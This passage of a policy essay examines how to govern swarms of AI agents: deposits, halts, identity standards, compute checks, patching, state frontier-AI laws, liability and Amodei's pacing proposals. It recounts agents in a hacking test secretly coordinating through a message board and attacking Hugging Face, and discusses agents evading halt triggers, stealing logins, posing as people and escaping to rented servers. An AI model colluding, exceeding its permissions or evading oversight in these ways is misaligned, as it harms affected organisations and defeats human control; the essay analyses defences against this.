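If cheating gains $100 and the operator catches one case in ten, the deposit has to be at least $1,000. Small businesses might struggle to afford that, and nobody knows the catch rate for cheating that has never come to light. The deposit also influences the owner more than the agent. It would have given OpenAI a reason to watch its test, but the agents were trying to pass the test and had no stake in OpenAI's money.

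Tomašev and colleagues would let an independent AI overseer decide when an owner loses the deposit. The research on shared errors suggests that such an overseer could make the same mistakes as the agents it judges, so owners would need a way to appeal to a person.

Small fees on messages between agents are meant to discourage spam and endless automated haggling. At a tenth of a cent per message, the 70,000 messages and files from the agents in the Hugging Face attack would have cost $70. At its peak, the Slammer worm made 55 million attempts to spread per second, which would have cost $55,000 per second, but nobody could have charged for them. Fees therefore discourage agents that send huge numbers of nearly worthless messages and stay inside the system that charges them. They hardly affect a group whose messages are valuable, or an intruder that uses someone else's account.

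Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful owners could lose customers to careless ones, as in the story of the fishing boats. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, but TRUSTe's history shows how that can go wrong.

### Automatic halts

A market could also slow down or stop when something unusual happens, such as a surge in messages between agents or one group taking an unusually large share of the computing power. Tomašev and colleagues would begin with small measures, such as limiting how often certain agents can act. The most drastic measure would pause all non-essential activity until someone had worked out the cause.

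A trigger based on sudden growth would probably have caught the message board in the Hugging Face case within hours, provided somebody was measuring traffic on the service. If agents knew the exact trigger, they could stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend secret triggers that change over time. But with secret triggers, outsiders could not check whether the operator was treating everyone alike.

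Halts can also make a crisis worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. The markets closed early twice in the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many traders had apparently hurried to sell before a halt could trap them. The five-second halt during the US crash of 2010 worked better, perhaps because it was too short to trap anyone.

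A halt could also stop the agents that order a hospital's medicines, so somebody would have to decide in advance which work is essential. Chan and colleagues suggest closing the channel that agents use while keeping open the one that people use. The hospital's staff could then place the orders themselves, provided they still knew how to do it.

Separate channels work only if agents use them. In January 2025, Chan and colleagues thought it might be urgent to encourage their use while agents still struggled with websites made for people. The agents that edited DseWiki no longer struggled with such websites. Websites can still offer faster service to agents that use a separate channel, but halting activity on that channel won't stop an agent that passes as a person.

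### Who would control the system

Whoever issues the IDs, runs the markets and orders the halts has power over everyone who depends on agents. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over these controls and disable them or use them as weapons. An ID provider could also refuse to recognise its competitors' IDs.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would rather divide the powers among several institutions, as financial markets do. In the example of the school, one organisation could suspend the agent's certificate and another could hear the school's appeal. This would slow some decisions, but an operator could still act at once in an emergency, as long as someone else reviewed the decision soon afterwards.

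A poor design could also be hard to replace once everyone uses it. The system internet providers use to tell each other which routes they offer doesn't verify their claims. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it offline worldwide. A more secure version exists, but Chan and colleagues note that providers have been slow to adopt it because each one gains little until many others have switched. Agent standards could be hard to replace for the same reason, which is a reason not to rush them.

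### Agent identity standards in late 2026

NIST has taken its time over agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, set out open questions about how to identify agents, check their credentials and revoke their keys. NIST proposed a demonstration project inside companies and asked for comments. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on NIST's next steps in November.

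NIST also launched a broader programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on 17 February. The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) called it potentially the most consequential federal initiative for autonomous AI. In October, NIST published a blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* points out that the proposed project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so the results should help a company manage its own agents but would not help the owner of a public wiki.

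In September, NIST (2026) finalised a less ambitious project, a set of guidelines on protecting access tokens. These tokens are digital passes that let software into a system without a password. The guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke them. Following such advice would make stolen tokens less useful to any agent, whoever built it.

Elsewhere, groups are still discussing how to identify and control agents. Flanagan reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). An OpenID Foundation (2026) working group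 told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed controls than most identity systems yet provide.

Companies are building their own tools. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025, so a website can confirm which product sent them, but not which user the agent was acting for. Google announced a payment protocol that year in which users sign a record of what an agent may buy. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform Nvidia introduced in September 2026 that controls what an agent can access, with optional monitoring in the hardware. Enterprise Security Tech reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advise companies to give every agent its own identity and narrow permissions.

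| Measure | In use | In trials or on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company logins, and signed requests from some products | An ID that every website recognises |
| Tracing an agent to its user | Developers' account records | Searches for planted phrases |
| Human approval | Confirmation requests in many products | Common rules on what needs approval |
| Reversal | Card refunds and payments held by a third party | Routine reversal of agents' other actions |
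| Agent markets | Ordinary online markets that admit agents | Closed markets with reputations and deposits |
| Automatic halts | Limits on how often a visitor can use a website | Halts covering many companies' agents |

Nearly everything in the middle column existed before AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures they propose still need development. Nobody has shown that a market with all of these measures would stop a determined swarm of agents.

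### Checks on who rents computing power

Cloud companies could make it harder for agents that never show an ID to get hardware. Strong models need expensive hardware, so a swarm that leaves its developer's servers has to rent or steal some. Many providers already ask for payment details, but a stolen card may be enough to pass that check. Providers could also check new customers as banks do, by confirming who they are and where their money comes from. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers.

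There is modest evidence that stricter checks would help, since identity checks were among the obstacles in the 2025 tests of self-replication. More capable agents may be better at passing them, and an agent could also pay a person to open the account. An agent that steals an existing customer's login avoids the check. Providers must therefore also watch for strange behaviour, such as a school's account suddenly renting 16 AI chips in the middle of the night. They can see this from the bill without reading the customer's files.

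Checks designed for companies that train large models would miss such a swarm. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations for training. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, 16 chips would need

10^26 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 500 years, to reach it. Yet 16 chips can run a trillion-parameter model. A threshold low enough to notice them would cover many universities and small companies, so the check would have to be quick and cheap.

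These checks apply equally to open-weight models that run on rented chips. They don't cover people who own suitable hardware, or small models on hijacked TV boxes. They also give more power to a few large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power and develop AI themselves. A provider should have to give reasons when it refuses a customer, and shouldn't be able to use the checks against a competitor.

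### Repairing software that everyone uses

Fixing a software flaw protects against agents, criminals and hostile governments. It doesn't require a register of users, and it works whether or not the attacker uses an open-weight model. Software companies already repair flaws routinely, and AI has made finding them cheaper. In the final of a US defence research competition in August 2025, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Anthropic's swarm later found hundreds of flaws in open-source projects.

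Finding flaws faster than people can repair them could make matters worse, because volunteers maintain many open-source projects. A swarm that sends them hundreds of reports should also send tested repairs. Owners then have to install the new version, and its release can show attackers where the flaw was. If, for example, half of the remaining vulnerable machines received the repair each week, about 74% would still be vulnerable after three days and about 6% after four weeks. An agent that could turn the published repair into an attack within three days would find most of its targets still vulnerable.

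Automatic updates shorten that period, but a faulty one can do widespread damage. CrowdStrike's affected 8.5 million computers, even though the company withdrew it within two hours. Companies can limit the damage by updating a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to only 1% of those computers during the two hours, about 85,000 would have been affected. A two-hour delay is short compared with the weeks that many owners take to install a repair.

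Hospitals, schools and utilities often take much longer to install security fixes. A hospital can't restart a scanner whenever an update arrives, and a small water company may have no security staff. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and thousands of patients lost their appointments. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months before the worm spread.

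US agencies have offered some help. CISA has offered water utilities free scans for known weaknesses, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission set up a three-year, $200 million cybersecurity pilot for schools and libraries. Split evenly among the roughly 100,000 US public schools, the money would come to about $2,000 each, so the pilot could pay for serious improvements at only a small share of them.

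Past botnets suggest that paying for repairs would do more than issuing another warning. National clean-up programmes made no visible difference to Conficker, whereas Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers itself after the Mirai attack. A regional team of technicians could do the same for small hospitals and water companies, and could disconnect from the internet any machines that are too old to repair. This would cost more than a scan, but it wouldn't depend on an overworked school or clinic finding someone to act on the results.

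## Precautions by law and agreement between governments

AI companies can drop voluntary precautions that become too expensive. A law can make precautions compulsory, even for competitors that never promised to take them. Proposals range from requiring companies to report accidents to banning the most advanced systems. By early December 2026, the US Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI, so the main American rules were state laws.

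### Reporting incidents

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. The laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as a way to collect evidence for later rules.

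In all three states, a large developer is one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone's life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
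| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group and much less for the largest. New York had planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers cut them to bring the act closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Bad publicity will probably worry companies more than the fines.

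Incident reports could help people notice in time if agents coordinate. If one company reports that its agents have been leaving each other messages, others can look for the same behaviour. However, the laws might not have required OpenAI to report the message board that its staff saw in May. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer can also qualify, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), in New York the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it.

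The attack on Hugging Face is a borderline case. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking a hacking test, though not one meant to make them deceive OpenAI. Even if the attack qualified for reporting, OpenAI couldn't have reported it until a week after it ended, when the company learned that its agents were involved. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, and a similar rule for AI could have covered the events of May and June, but the states would then have to sort through many more reports, most of them trivial.

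### Audits and the power to block a model

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from trusting companies' own documents to verifying them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a compliance audit, so it should show whether a company follows the rules and its own safety plan, but a company with a weak plan could still pass.

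Such an audit could make it harder for agents to access valuable systems, provided the plan covers how the company isolates its tests. But a yearly audit would be too infrequent to reliably catch problems that develop quickly. OpenAI's agents went from their first known note to the attack on Hugging Face in two months, which could easily fall between two audits.

In June, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) and argued that a government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails safety tests. In November, he extended the proposal to models that a company trains or uses only internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). The extension matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

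Tests of this kind could prevent many agents from sharing a harmful goal, since every copy of a model has the same flaws. The testers would have to run groups of agents, which is expensive, and the agency would need staff who understand the results. The agency would also have great power over companies, so Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking a model that keeps officials from doing it arbitrarily or in secret.

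### Harm that no single company causes

None of the three state laws directly addresses harm that arises when several companies' agents interact. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk in its bill as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". New York and California use very similar definitions.

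The words "materially contribute" could cover a model that causes a disaster together with a competitor's. But each developer has to assess only its own models, and nobody has a duty to examine the combination. A developer may also be unable to foresee how its models will behave with agents it can't test. The requirement of a single incident also excludes a gradual loss of control, in which no event does much harm by itself.

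The European Union's AI Act has the same gap, because it places duties on the provider of each model. The code of practice that helps providers comply with the act lists a tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk that providers should consider, but it doesn't make two providers test their agents together. The EU's penalties are heavier than the American states', at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

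*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that consultants write mostly about threats to single organisations because those organisations pay for protection. Preventing a failure that spreads through many organisations is a job for governments, which hardly discuss it. The essay suggests that governments require or encourage companies to test how different models interact and publish the results. Companies may not want to show each other their unreleased models, so a public laboratory could run the tests. It could not test every combination of models, but could start with the few that most agents run on.

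### Who pays when two companies' agents cause harm

Liability gives companies a financial reason to restrict their agents' access and monitor the agents, but only if the companies expect to have to pay. It therefore bears on the premises about access and unnoticed coordination. Victims can't sue under New York's RAISE Act itself, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information. They can still sue under existing law, because the act leaves it intact, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* shows.

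Existing law often requires the victim to prove that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Amodei would keep this rule for AI. He adds, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that obeying safety regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. Cal Newport favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI agents cause even if it was careful.

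The difference matters most when two agents do damage that neither would have done alone. In an invented example, a warehouse stores medicines that have to stay cold. An electricity company's agent offers customers money to use less power for two hours. The agent of the contractor that runs the warehouse's cooling system accepts, because the medicines can safely go two hours without cooling. The electricity company's agent notices that this customer always accepts, so it keeps repeating the offer as each two-hour period ends. After ten hours without cooling, $2 million worth of medicine has spoiled.

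Each agent did what its owner wanted, and each would have passed if tested alone. The warehouse sues both companies. If a court holds the contractor 70% responsible and the electricity company 30%, but the contractor has only $400,000, the amount the warehouse recovers depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | What the warehouse must prove | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the court finds that both companies took reasonable care | Carelessness | Nothing |
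| Negligence, with each company owing only its share | Carelessness | $1 million |
| Negligence, with each company liable for the whole loss | Carelessness | $2 million |
| Strict liability, with each company liable for the whole loss | That the agents caused the loss | $2 million |

In the second case, the electricity company pays $600,000 and the contractor pays the $400,000 it has. When each company is liable for the whole loss, the electricity company also pays the $1 million that the contractor can't. American states differ on when they allow this.

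To decide what counts as reasonable care, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < p × L,

where p is the probability of the loss that the precaution would remove and L is its size. Suppose that a limit on how long the cooling can stay off would cost $5,000 a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the contractor should have paid for the limit. But the warehouse has to show that the contractor could have known about the 1% chance, which is difficult if nobody had tested the two agents together.

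Strict liability avoids that argument and gives both companies a reason to look for such dangers in advance. That incentive weakens as more companies are involved. If two companies expect to split the loss equally, each expects to pay $10,000 a year, so either would gain by paying $5,000 for the limit. If ten companies expect to split it equally, each expects to pay only $2,000, and none would buy the limit alone. They could share the cost, but only if they knew that their agents were connected.

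New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and let an injured person claim the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage. The rules protect only individuals, so the warehouse company could not use them.

Liability is a poor deterrent for the worst outcomes, partly because there might be no court to sue in after a lasting takeover. Also, a company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to prevent the other $90 billion. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because insurers would want to inspect the company's precautions before covering it.

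### Amodei's plan to slow development

In September 2026, Amodei's first essay on pacing proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, common limits among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. Current models are capable enough to study, and Amodei thinks studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

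The second essay, published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for laws covering companies at or near the frontier. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

| Principle | What the law would require | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally | State laws require some risk assessments |
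| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed testers, with power to block a model | Illinois will require audits from 2028 but gives auditors no such power |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Anthropic has voluntarily let some in, and OpenAI has a narrower programme |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait before a much more capable model can help build its successor | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait |
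| Pacing | An agency that blocks models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards | Anthropic has delayed its next model |

The fourth principle is meant to keep AI systems from building better AI systems faster than people can follow. Suppose, as a simple model, that the next generation of AI takes 180 days to develop and that each later one takes half as long as the one before, because better models do more of the work. If the company waits d days after each generation, the time until n generations are ready to use is

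360 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + nd days.

With no wait, six generations take 354 days, and under the formula the total never exceeds 360 days, however many generations follow. A 14-day wait per generation prevents this by allowing at most 26 generations a year, and six then take about 14 months. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Six generations would then take about two to two and a half years.

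The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Anthropic also lets its newest model do safety and security work immediately. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when it is sensible to stop the car. The 14-day wait is short, but Anthropic calls it an experiment and may lengthen it.

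In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers to block models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Such a threshold could prevent a model from surviving a shutdown, for instance by blocking any model that can copy itself to other computers until its developer can contain it. Slower development also gives owners of vulnerable computers more time to repair them, but it does not affect models that are already public.

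Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times reported that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. More than 100 additional staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, according to Parekh.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the September essay. Parekh also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, as an opponent. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on AI's abilities that would rise only as safeguards improved. They did not propose a way to enforce these limits.

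The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

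Some critics think Amodei's plan serves Anthropic. Berkowitz reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in the company. Regulation can favour large firms because much of its cost is fixed. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Exempting small companies removes much of this problem, and a waiting period is hardest on the company with the best model. But an agency that can forbid training could still keep newcomers out, particularly if it relied on the leading companies for advice.

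Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei's motives but draws a different conclusion. Karpf points out that bank examiners are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas the evaluators inside Anthropic cannot. This is an argument for stronger laws, and Amodei partly answers it in his second essay by asking for an agency that can block a model.

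Delay also postpones benefits such as cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, replies that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would leave progress much faster than today's. Rao (2026) even argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that a smoother pace would get people to advanced AI sooner. A delay of a few weeks would matter little in medicine, where clinical trials take years. A delay of several years could lead to many deaths, and its supporters would have to show that it prevents something worse.

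### Banning the most advanced systems

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by early December.

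An effective ban would stop people from building the systems most likely to satisfy all five premises of the takeover argument. It would not remove existing agents, and the ones that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent. Only the bill's broader provisions, on precursors and the pause, could affect such systems.

Broad provisions are also hard to define. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A ban on software that "improves itself" could cover a spam filter that learns from its mistakes. Lawmakers can exclude ordinary software by covering only models trained with enormous computing power, as California does with its threshold of 10^26 calculations. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models each year. A definition based on what a model can do would stay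 useful for longer, but someone would have to test the model to know whether it was illegal.

Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This has the same difficulty, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. A ban on any help from AI would stop most of their current work, while a company might comply with a ban on development without people by keeping one employee who approves everything. Amodei's waiting period avoids this difficulty because it applies however much people contribute.

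### If rivals abroad do not slow down

A national limit might only give another country the lead. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, and two waits of 90 days would use up all of a six-month lead.

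Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This argument assumes that Chinese companies rely heavily on American work, and they would rely on it less as they caught up. Amodei would also tighten controls on selling advanced chips to China, which could preserve the American lead for longer but might make China less willing to cooperate.

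David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, called in the Guardian in March 2026 for international limits on AI. An agreement would remove much of the fear of falling behind, provided each government could check that the others were complying. Inspectors could count chips and look for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily. They would find it much harder to detect a better training method, or a stolen model on a few servers. Countries might therefore agree more easily to limit very large training runs than to ban all dangerous models.

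The United States and China have taken a smaller step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline does not limit what either country builds, but it could help stop an escaped swarm from surviving. A swarm that escapes in one country can rent servers in another, and officials who learned of the escape within hours could ask the other government to find those servers and switch them off.
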